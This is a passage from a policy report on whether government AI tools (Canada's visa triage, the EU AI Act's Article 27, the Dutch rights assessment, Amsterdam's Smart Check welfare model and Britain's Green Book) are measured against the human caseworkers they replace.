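Approval rates are harder to interpret. Meurrens Law reports that IRCC recorded them for each visitor visa tier up to January 2020. But the tiers are designed to differ, so a lower rate in Tier 3 would not show that sorting had harmed anyone. According to New Canadian Media, no independent review has examined whether the system produces uneven results.

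### The University of Toronto study

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the department's account of the visitor visa system with what applicants write about it. They examined how the impact assessment and the National Research Council's review each described official procedures, officers' discretion and the algorithm. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. They then closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which contained roughly 160 posts, or about 5% of the total.

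The study's title comes from a post about a traveller who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He had reported C$1,500 for the stay, and the refusal letter called his finances insufficient. Das and colleagues found many applicants trying to work out the criteria, such as how much money in the bank is enough, from one another's results. They use the term epistemic asymmetry for this gap between officials, who can follow the system's logic, and the people it sorts, who cannot.

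Applicants suspected that their nationality or visa office affected how the department handled their applications, while the official documents describe a uniform procedure. Delays disrupted weddings, job offers and plans for parents to help with a new baby, although the department had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

The study is good evidence of how the process feels to people who post about it, but it cannot show what the software did. People with refusals and long waits probably post more than people with quick approvals, and none of them can see how the system sorted their application. Visitors also waited and puzzled over refusal letters before 2018, and Das and colleagues did not compare the periods before and after. Their point about waiting is still a useful criticism of the assessment, because waiting time is the main thing these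 tools change, and applicants' losses from delay are easy to overlook among the form's dozens of yes-or-no questions. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

### Whether a comparison changed a design or a launch

One comparison does seem to have affected a design, but it was between two kinds of software. The National Research Council suggested trying more complex models than a decision tree, such as neural networks. IRCC kept the tree because people can follow how it reaches a result, and someone who worked on the system told Nalbandian that the opaque alternative had not performed much better. The ban on automated refusals was based on principle. An official told Schwarzmann that a refusal must rest on an "objective, verifiable fact", an argument that did not require anyone to measure how well officers refuse people.

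The results from China and India may have helped persuade the department to extend the visitor visa system to all countries in January 2022. The department cited the 87% figure to Parliament the following month, and IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* (2023) described its automation technologies as "proven". There is no public sign that a comparison with officers ever delayed, narrowed or stopped one of these tools. Global Affairs Canada's review led the department to clarify its checks on the youth exchange tool, which it launched in November 2023. Outsiders had little chance to influence the work permit tools because the department published its assessment on September 25, 2023, and announced the tools the next day.

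## European Union law and the Dutch fundamental rights assessment

European Union law has no equivalent of Canada's question about how well the existing service performs. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will require public authorities to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights, but not whether it performs better or worse than the staff it replaces. Data protection law comes somewhat closer, because an authority must justify its use of personal data and may have to explain why a less intrusive method would not be enough. The Dutch government offers a questionnaire that covers how much an algorithm would improve on "the present situation", but authorities have no legal duty to use it.

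### The six items in Article 27

Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before they deploy a high-risk system, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. "High-risk" is a legal category that takes in many uses in employment, education, policing, migration, the courts and access to essential services such as benefits. (Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt from this assessment.)

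The European Commission's online copy of *Article 27*, on its AI Act Service Desk, lists six things the assessment must contain. The table's last column applies them to the invented benefits office from earlier.

| Item | What the authority must describe | What the benefits office could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Its processes in which it will use the system | How caseworkers decide claims today |
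| (b) | The period and frequency of use | How long claims take at present |
| (c) | The people and groups likely to be affected | Which groups caseworkers already treat worse |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them | How often caseworkers cause the same harm |
| (e) | Human oversight | How accurate the overseers are without the tool |
| (f) | What it will do if the harm occurs, including complaints | Whether caseworkers could take the work back |

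The list does not include the existing process or an option without AI. Item (a) comes closest, but it concerns the processes in which the authority "will" use the system, so the authority need only describe how the office will run with the tool.

The list also leaves out benefits, which makes any comparison one-sided. Under item (d), the benefits office would report that its tool may wrongly deny about 600 people a year, without having to add that caseworkers wrongly deny 300. If a better tool cut wrongful denials from 300 to 150, the assessment would list 150 possible harms but have no item for the 150 that the tool prevents. US agencies must at least state an expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes".

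One defence of the omission is that Article 27 protects rights, and a claimant whom a tool unlawfully refuses is wronged even if a caseworker would have done the same. This is a good reason not to let an authority excuse a harmful tool by pointing to harm done by its staff, but a weaker reason to ignore the staff altogether, because an authority that rejects the tool will keep relying on its staff.

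An authority can rely "in similar cases" on an earlier assessment or on one from the system's supplier. The supplier will not know how often a particular office's caseworkers are wrong. The authority then sends the completed form to the national regulator, called a market surveillance authority, but does not need its approval. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in an EU database. Each country decides to what extent it will fine public authorities that break the rules.

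Some tools in these fields do not need the assessment because they do not count as high-risk. Unless a system profiles people, its supplier can conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. This resembles the American argument over "principal basis", except that here the supplier makes it. The supplier must document its reasons and register the system, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the requirement to include a short summary of those reasons in the registration.

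The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) had warned about this exemption. In a report on high-risk AI, FRA (2025) found that many developers and users of such systems do not know how to assess the risks to people's rights. In its press release, FRA called for a narrow reading of the exemption and clear guidance on the assessments. It also wanted a broad definition of AI, because simpler systems can discriminate too. Under a narrow definition, an authority could avoid the assessment by choosing simpler software, regardless of how it affected claimants.

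### A duty postponed to December 2027

No authority has to comply with Article 27 yet. The duty was to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027, for the kinds of use listed above. The reasons given in its preamble are delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national regulators. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, notes that several countries had still not appointed authorities to supervise certain systems. It describes the changes as a targeted intervention that left the Act's core obligations unchanged.

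Authorities that use systems already on the market have longer to comply, until August 2, 2030, as long as the design of those systems does not change significantly. This grace period applies to a product's type and model, not to each individual copy. An authority could therefore apparently start using a product in 2029 that its supplier first sold in 2027, and still have until August 2030.

That delay could make it impossible to compare the tool with the old process. If the benefits office introduces its tool in November 2027 and assesses it in the summer of 2030, it will by then have had no unaided caseworker decisions to measure for more than two years.

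The Commission has not finished the template that authorities will have to use. According to its notice of November 16, 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft is open for comment until January 15, 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, wrote the draft with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). It is looking for organisations to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, the Commission will turn it into an online tool.

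The draft follows the structure of Article 27, so a question about the existing process would be an addition. It would fit most naturally under item (a), where an authority could describe how it does the work now, and with what results, before describing how it will use the tool. But the AI Office's task is to help authorities comply "in a simplified manner", and it may be reluctant to add questions that the Act does not require.

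The Omnibus also changed how the fundamental rights assessment fits with the older data protection assessment. *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the provision, shows both versions. Under the original wording, the fundamental rights assessment would "complement" the data protection assessment wherever the two overlapped. Now an authority may refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in. This saves work and makes the contents of the data protection assessment more important.

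### Necessity is a different test from a baseline

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. An organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment has four required parts:

- a description of the processing and its purposes
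- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
- an assessment of the risks to people
- the measures for dealing with those risks

The existing process and an option without AI are not required headings here either, but the second part can bring both in. Processing is hard to call necessary if the organisation could achieve the same purpose with less intrusion on people's privacy, and it may be able to do so by having caseworkers continue to decide claims. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines the two European assessments, puts necessity and proportionality in the data protection half, near the sections on limiting how much data is collected and how long it is stored.

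This legal test ranks options by how much they intrude, while a baseline comparison ranks them by how well they work, so the two can favour different options. Suppose the benefits office's tool needs every claimant's bank records to reach an 8% error rate, while caseworkers using only the application form get 10% wrong. The tool makes fewer errors, so the baseline comparison favours it. Now suppose that having a second caseworker read every denial would cut the caseworkers' error rate to 8.2%. The office would struggle to argue that the bank records are necessary, because it could get nearly the same result without them.

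Conversely, a tool that uses ten boxes on a form may intrude less than a caseworker who reads a claimant's whole file, including medical notes. The tool could do well on necessity while making more mistakes than the caseworker. A careful assessor would identify those mistakes under the risks to people, but again without comparing them with the caseworker's.

The two tests also need different evidence. Establishing a baseline requires counting errors in a sample of decisions, while a lawyer can argue necessity in a few paragraphs explaining why the alternatives would be too slow. A measured baseline would make that argument much more convincing, because an office can't really know that its caseworkers are unable to achieve the purpose until it knows what they do achieve. A regulator or judge could reasonably ask for the figures, but Article 35 does not require the office to have them.

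Unlike most of the rules covered so far, the legal test gives a court grounds to stop a system. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from different government bodies to flag possible fraud. The court relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own tests of necessity and proportionality, and found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. It did not need to find that SyRI was less accurate than investigators at identifying fraud. A court could stop a very accurate system on the same ground, and might allow a useless one that used little personal data.

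### What European buyers must ask of suppliers

EU procurement law governs how an authority chooses a supplier and leaves it free to decide whether it needs one. The preamble to the main directive, from 2014, states that the directive does not oblige a country to contract out services it wants to provide itself. The directive also does not require an authority that contracts out to show that its own staff were doing worse.

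For contracts above certain values, the authority must advertise, treat bidders equally and choose the "most economically advantageous tender", judged on cost or on a mix of price and quality. The authority compares the bids with each other, so the caseworkers' existing process is not part of the comparison.

An authority can still compare bids with the process they would replace, because the directive lets it set performance requirements and demand test results as proof. For example, a benefits office could set its caseworkers' rate of wrongful denials as the maximum for every bidder.

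The directive requires something like a comparison in one case. An authority must identify a need that products already on the market cannot meet before it can use an "innovation partnership", a procedure for paying companies to develop something new and then buying the result. However, this comparison is with other products, and an authority could complete it without considering how its staff do the work.

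The Commission scheduled a revision of the procurement directives for 2026. A duty on authorities to record, before they invite bids, how well their existing process works would fit better in those directives than in the AI Act, because an authority can complete its Article 27 assessment after it has signed the contract.

Public buyers can also choose to use model contractual clauses for AI, which the Commission's network of public buyers publishes and which developed from clauses that Amsterdam drafted in 2018. The version for high-risk systems commits the supplier to the AI Act's requirements to manage risks, use suitable data, document the system and deliver an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act itself will require suppliers to state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

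So a European buyer should eventually receive better evidence about the tool than many American agencies get. But like the vendor's "92% accurate", that evidence will cover only the tool, and the buyer will still need its own figure for the process the tool would replace.

### A proposal from the European Law Institute

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) set out a fuller assessment. A group of European judges and law professors drafted them while the AI Act was still a proposal, and they have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them. They cover any computational process that makes or supports a decision by a public authority, so they would apply to a points formula written by hand unless it is on a list of exempt systems.

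Two of the requirements go beyond Article 27. The authority would have to assess the system's performance, effectiveness and efficiency in achieving the public objectives laid down in law. It would also have to consider "whether there are reasonable alternatives to the envisaged system". That phrase is broad enough to include hiring reviewers or shortening a form, options that American agencies can ignore. But measuring a system against a statute's objectives does not show whether it achieves them better than the staff did. "Benchmarking" appears once, in a list of accountability measures, with no indication of what the benchmark should be.

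The rules on testing would make a comparison easy. The authority's staff would run the final test on the authority's own equipment, in conditions close to real life, and the authority would have to include the results in its report. This test could show how staff perform with the tool, but the institute, like OMB, does not ask the authority to test them without it.

For high-risk systems, a board of experts with no ties to the authority or the supplier would audit the report. The experts could inspect the code and data and try the system. The public would then have at least 30 days to comment, and the authority would have to give a reasoned final opinion. These checks are stronger than the American rule, which requires only review by a colleague inside the agency. An outside expert could object publicly that a report had no baseline.

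The authority could still go ahead at its own discretion because, according to the preface to the rules, the procedure "results in a report and not a licence". The rules would require the report before deployment but not necessarily before the purchase, although the contract would have to commit the supplier to cooperating.

### The Dutch questions

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) contains better questions about the existing process than any EU law. This 99-page workbook is for government organisations that are thinking of developing, buying, changing or using an algorithm. Because it covers buying, a team that follows the instructions will discuss alternatives before anyone signs a contract.

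The team should include the official who commissioned the project, legal and technical specialists, and somebody who knows the work itself. It may also invite a citizen panel or an interest group. The members work through four parts, which cover why they want an algorithm, what data and methods it will use, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights it affects. They record their answers and the main reasons for them.

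| Question | What the notes tell the team to consider | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1: "Why does it require an algorithm?" | Why it may be "a better solution than a non-automated or non-digital process" | Name the alternatives |
| 1.2: What is the objective? | Figures where possible, so that the organisation can check performance later | None, but a comparison needs it |
| 4.5: Is the algorithm a suitable means? | How great the benefit is "relative to the present situation" | State current performance, at least in words |
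| 4.6: Is this specific algorithm necessary? | "Are non-algorithmic tools available?" | Name the alternatives |
| 4.7: Is there a reasonable balance between the aims and the rights? | Whether the aims are weighty enough | Act on the result, but not on a comparison with staff |

The ministry calls for a comparison most directly in its notes on question 4.5. It gives the example of predicting who will fall into debt, and tells the team to compare professionals' judgement of that risk with the algorithm's predictions. It also tells the team to count the cost of building and auditing the algorithm before claiming any savings. Amsterdam made this kind of comparison when it tested a welfare screening model against its caseworkers.

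Most organisations will do less, because the ministry asks for "a realistic prognosis", not a trial. The comparison also appears only in the notes. The question itself is whether the algorithm is suitable, and a hurried team could answer that without considering the staff.

The ministry asks for more evidence when an algorithm interferes more seriously with people's rights. The team rates the interference with each affected right as red, yellow or green, and a red rating requires a far more rigorous investigation of whether the algorithm will achieve its aims. The ministry admits that there is no objectively right colour and wants the team to explain its choice. Matching the evidence to the seriousness is sensible, since an office can't test everything on 2,000 claims. But the commissioning official has an interest in a less serious rating, and nobody outside the team has to check it.

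In several places the workbook comes closer than the American or Canadian rules to requiring organisations to act on the result. If an algorithm cannot achieve certain objectives but affects people's rights, the organisation must in principle not deploy it. Expecting many wrong results in either direction may be reason enough not to build an algorithm, certainly if it is rated red. If doubts remain after safeguards about whether an algorithm rated red or yellow is necessary, there is "very good reason" to consider dropping it.

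These instructions all depend on words such as "many", which are much easier to apply with a baseline. A team might tolerate the benefits office's rate of wrongful denials with the tool, but would probably find that rate alarming if it learned that caseworkers wrongly deny half as many people.

The ministry offers no rule for the harder case, in which an alternative works slightly less well but intrudes less, and recommends "an open discussion". That is probably right, since the answer depends on the size of both differences, but the discussion won't be of much use if the team has measured neither.

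The ministry's own worked example reaches a conclusion without figures. In it, an imaginary algorithm for finding social security fraud would lead officials to check some groups more often than others. The ministry rates the indirect discrimination as red and concludes that the benefits do not outweigh it, even with safeguards. But under suitability, where the comparison with the present situation belongs, it has written only "Yes because …". The conclusion may be right, and for discrimination this serious it might be right at any level of accuracy. In a closer case, the conclusion would depend on the missing comparison.

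Nothing in the workbook makes its use compulsory. The ministry calls it a "discussion and decision-making tool", in which the organisation records its reasons so that it can account for them later. In March 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion, which does not have the force of law, calling for a mandatory assessment of this type before the government uses algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The GDPR requires a data protection assessment in some cases, but the ministry warns that this assessment cannot replace the workbook because it mainly covers personal data.

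### What the Dutch auditors found

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the central government, examined nine algorithms used by Dutch organisations and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

*Focus on AI in central government* (2024) was a wider survey, in which seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and for about a third they did not know whether the system was performing as expected. Only 5% of the 433 were in the government's public algorithm register. The organisations reported these figures themselves, so the accuracy depends on how well they knew their own systems.

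The finding about performance is the most relevant here, and it is probably too favorable. A system performs "as expected" if it does what its owners expected, and they may have taken their expectations from the supplier. The benefits office could truthfully have said "as expected" about a tool that doubled its wrongful denials.

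## Amsterdam's test of a welfare screening model against its caseworkers

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model for choosing which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city measured how often the model wrongly flagged applicants from different groups, and did the same for its caseworkers. It then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, found signs of bias and abandoned it. Caseworkers went back to choosing the applications, although the city's figures had shown that they were biased too.

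Most of the public evidence comes from an investigation that Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods, and the main article is also available as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam gave the reporters its code and documents but could not legally share applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests on the real data and sent back totals. The staff could not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results, so the figures are slightly uncertain.

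### How the city chose applications to investigate

When somebody applied for welfare, a caseworker checked the form and documents. If something looked wrong, the caseworker could refer the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. An investigation could delay payment and could end in a refusal, a lower benefit or a corrected form. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

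Smart Check would take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep people out of debt, since recipients must repay any benefit they were not entitled to. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

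### What the model learned from

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Each was labelled as worth investigating or not, a distinction the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model scored new applications on 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a contribution from each characteristic so that staff can see what raised a score. A score above 0.56 flagged an application for investigation.

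City staff had picked all the training cases, so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of those cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

A model trained on such cases will exaggerate the risk in ordinary applications. Suppose that half the training cases and 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, and that the two sets have no other relevant differences. Among the training cases, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Among ordinary applications, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of even, so the same score means odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a chance of roughly 9%. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city's cut-off was probably too low, which the city could easily have fixed.

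### How the city measured fairness

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share it flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
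| False discovery rate | Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false discovery rate. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

The false positive share was also more practical to calculate, because the city needed to know only how its investigations ended and how many people in each group had applied. The false positive rate depends on how many people in each group were not worth investigating, including people nobody investigated, so it is subject to the selective labels problem. The city could use the false positive share for both the model and the caseworkers, although it does not account for faulty applications that either of them missed.

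Equalising one measure between groups can widen the gap in another. If the team had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.70%, and the model had still correctly flagged 35.36% of them, 28% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong. The figure for Dutch applicants was 40%. The gap in this share, called the false discovery rate, would have grown from 6 percentage points to 12. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew substantially when the city corrected the model.

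### The first version and the attempt to correct it

The city ran the first version on applications from April 26, 2021, to March 28, 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women.

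Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and overall they were less biased against vulnerable groups. If the city had tested only the model, it could not have known that switching to it would shift wrongful flags from one set of people to another.

The team tried to fix the bias by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases were worth investigating. The team could count each of those 60 non-Western cases as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19. The non-Western total would still be 100, but only 52.5 would count as worth investigating. Opposite adjustments would raise the Western figure to 52.5 as well. The model would then be less likely to treat a characteristic that is more common among non-Western applicants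 as a warning sign.

In tests, reweighting removed most of the bias by nationality. The bias against men, which the team did not try to correct, remained, and the model became less fair to full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against a subgroup such as migrant women.

The city's internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. The city's entry for the model in the government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says that the model made better selections than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after abandoning the model, but left both claims in place.

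### Results of the live pilot

The pilot ran between April and August 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The results below compare the caseworkers with each version of the model.

| | Caseworkers | First version | Reweighted version in tests | Reweighted version in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Roughly equal | Dutch |
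| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Number of investigations | About 7% of beneficiaries flagged | No comparison reported | No comparison reported | More than under caseworkers |
| Accuracy of selections | The baseline | No comparison reported | 20% better than caseworkers | About the same as caseworkers |

The city gives a more favourable account of the model's accuracy. According to a summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the result on bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the reporters' findings. If the number of investigations rose and about the same share found a problem, needless investigations must have risen too. The reporters' account is more convincing because they published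 the underlying counts, while the platform's summary has no figures.

The finding that the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men was less certain than it sounds. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. Even a model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in six. By the method used earlier for the invented benefits office, the city would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex to detect such a difference reliably, four times as many as it had. If the rate of wrongful flags had been higher, the same 22% difference would have been stronger evidence of bias.

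The pilot also did not compare the model's bias with the caseworkers' on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. The city's register entry probably explains the difference. The model labelled every application, an enforcement officer checked those it had flagged, and other staff could still refer any of the others. The staff knew how the model had labelled each application, so their choices do not show whom they would have picked without it.

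A better pilot would have had caseworkers screen the same applications without seeing the model's scores. Investigators could then have examined every application that either the caseworkers or the model flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. This would have required more investigations during the pilot, although the project was meant to reduce them.

### Why the city measured its caseworkers

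No law required Amsterdam to compare the model with its caseworkers. The AI Act did not exist when the project began. The city completed the Dutch fundamental rights assessment, which suggests such a comparison, but that assessment was voluntary.

The city also had its own rules for managing algorithms, but these were unfinished. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office, the mayor and aldermen promised to clarify who should test algorithms for bias and when, but did not promise similar tests of staff.

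The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, influenced the design. After it objected to the use of age and other characteristics, the team removed several of them. But the council wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. There is no sign that the council asked the city to measure the caseworkers.

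The comparison most likely came from the project team's own goals. According to internal documents, the model was meant to outperform caseworkers and avoid bias, and the team could not show that it outperformed them without knowing how well they performed. While training the model, the team collected data on whom caseworkers had wrongly flagged.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023, saying the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify continuing after a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

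The bias result therefore seems to have led the city to cancel the project, but politics determined how much bias the city would accept. The team had known before the pilot that the city would cancel the project if the bias could not be corrected. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes growing political pressure. Earlier that month, de Zwart had advised the city to stop because it had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk.

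Cost probably mattered less. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. That is less than a quarter of the savings it had projected for one year. But Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to make personal contact with residents. A comparison with existing caseworkers leaves out that alternative.

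The comparison with caseworkers had little visible effect on the final decision. Groot Wassink wanted certainty that the model did not discriminate, a standard the caseworkers had already failed to meet. In the pilot, the model's errors disadvantaged the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, women and Dutch nationals, so it would have been useful to know whether the model or the caseworkers made more of these errors.

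The local audit office had recently advised the mayor and aldermen to discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to demand. They agreed in October 2023 and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check before that discussion took place. The council accepted his decision in April 2024.

### The dispute over going back to caseworkers

The pilot was arguably a success for the city's safeguards. Amsterdam tested the model on past applications, corrected a fault, tried it on a limited number of real people and stopped when the results were poor. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, approved of the city's willingness to find out whether the model worked instead of assuming it did.

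Critics of the project reply that a good safeguard would have stopped it sooner. The Participation Council had called for the project to end more than a year before the pilot, and city council members heard about it only in the month the pilot was due to begin. De Koning, by contrast, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that might have produced enough applications to settle the question of bias.

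Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues that the city avoided a harder problem. Stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers, whose selections were also biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why the city held the model to a higher standard than people and notes that the city made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers' bias.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, says the council had always called the existing process discriminatory, so its opposition to the model was never a defence of the caseworkers. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in disputes, says software could make errors harder to correct by letting officials hide behind "digital walls". On this view, a biased caseworker may be easier to challenge than an equally biased model.

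Berkers and Chen are right about the double standard, but the city still had reason enough to drop Smart Check. According to the reporters' figures, the model put more people through investigations than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them. The city's decision to stop measuring the caseworkers was harder to justify. It could have kept measuring them without any AI by recording how each investigation ended and calculating each year what share of each group caseworkers had wrongly flagged.

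The law gives Dutch authorities little reason to make this comparison. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, describes five conditions that the Dutch data protection authority set out in October 2024 for public bodies that profile people without specific legislation. Two of them call for checks for discrimination, before and during use. The conditions apply to the profiling, so an authority that returns to caseworkers' judgement no longer has to meet them.

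### What the city has done since

Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In their letter to the audit office, the mayor and aldermen had agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

After an anonymous message about racism in the welfare department, the city appointed an independent commission to study documents and interview employees, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council. The city has also added the topic of unconscious bias to a training course for employees who deal with the public. These steps may improve how staff treat applicants, but the city would need figures on whom caseworkers wrongly flag to know whether their selections had become fairer.

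Bodaar says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. It still uses algorithms elsewhere. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used one since July 2025 to find requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, with an employee making the final decision. De Zwart had suggested going further, with an algorithm that looks for people entitled to welfare who have never applied.

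## Britain's rules and a benefit-fraud model tested against random selection

Amsterdam compared its welfare model with the caseworkers it would have replaced, while Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, compared its fraud model with a random sample of cases. DWP's comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model improved on what the department did before. One British rule requires departments to compare major spending proposals with continuing as they are. Another requires them to publish a record of each tool, with a field for the process it replaced.

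### Business as usual in the Green Book

British departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow the Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending. The guidance, last updated in February 2026, covers appraisal, which means working out the costs, benefits and risks of different options before anyone approves one.

Officials first set out the reasons for acting and the objectives. They then list a wide range of options, drop those that would not meet the objectives, and analyse the resulting shortlist in detail before recommending one. Business as usual, the expected outcome if current arrangements continue, stays on the shortlist even if it does not meet the objectives, because the other options are compared with it.

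For an AI purchase, this goes further than the American and Canadian questionnaires. The invented benefits office would have to consider a range of options, which could include more reviewers, a shorter form or a second reading of every denial. Its benchmark would also have to include improvements already planned. If the office has the budget to hire ten reviewers next year, their effect counts as part of business as usual, not as a benefit of the tool. Officials should show the full costs and benefits of business as usual instead of setting them to zero. They should also describe it fairly, since exaggerating its faults makes any proposal look better.

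The Treasury also wants officials to calculate "switching values", the points at which a change in an assumption would make an option no longer worth choosing. The weight of 1.7 calculated earlier for the benefits office is a switching value, but it leaves out the cost of the tool. Suppose each wrongful payment costs society £1,000 and the tool costs £200,000 a year. Preventing 500 wrongful payments is worth £500,000, or £300,000 after paying for the tool. That is £1,000 for each of the 300 extra wrongful denials, so the tool is worth buying only if a wrongful denial does less harm than a wrongful payment, and few people would say that it does.

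The weakness of an appraisal is that it consists of forecasts. Officials must correct for optimism by raising their estimates of costs and lowering their estimates of benefits, but nobody has to test the tool and the caseworkers on the same claims. If officials can't put a monetary value on business as usual, they are allowed to describe it in words. They could do better in the last of the three stages of a business case, when they revisit the appraisal after the procurement process. By then bidders may have run their tools on the office's own claims, and officials could replace the forecasts with the results.

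An agency can also defeat the comparison through its choice of objective. The Treasury prefers objectives about outcomes, such as fewer wrong decisions, but it allows objectives about outputs if a larger programme has already established the need for them. A project inside an approved AI programme could therefore have the objective of introducing an AI claims tool. Business as usual would stay on the shortlist and lose automatically, because an option that doesn't meet the objectives can't count as value for money. (Britain's 2020 guidelines for buying AI, which leave the choice of whether to use AI to a separate guide, don't fill this gap.)

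Officials may scale an appraisal to a proposal's cost and risk, so a small tool may get only a brief one. The result is advice, which ministers can reject.

### A published field for the previous process

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is Britain's version of a public register. It became mandatory in February 2024 for departments and for arm's-length bodies that serve the public directly, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. According to the UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the standard is most relevant to tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that interact with the public.

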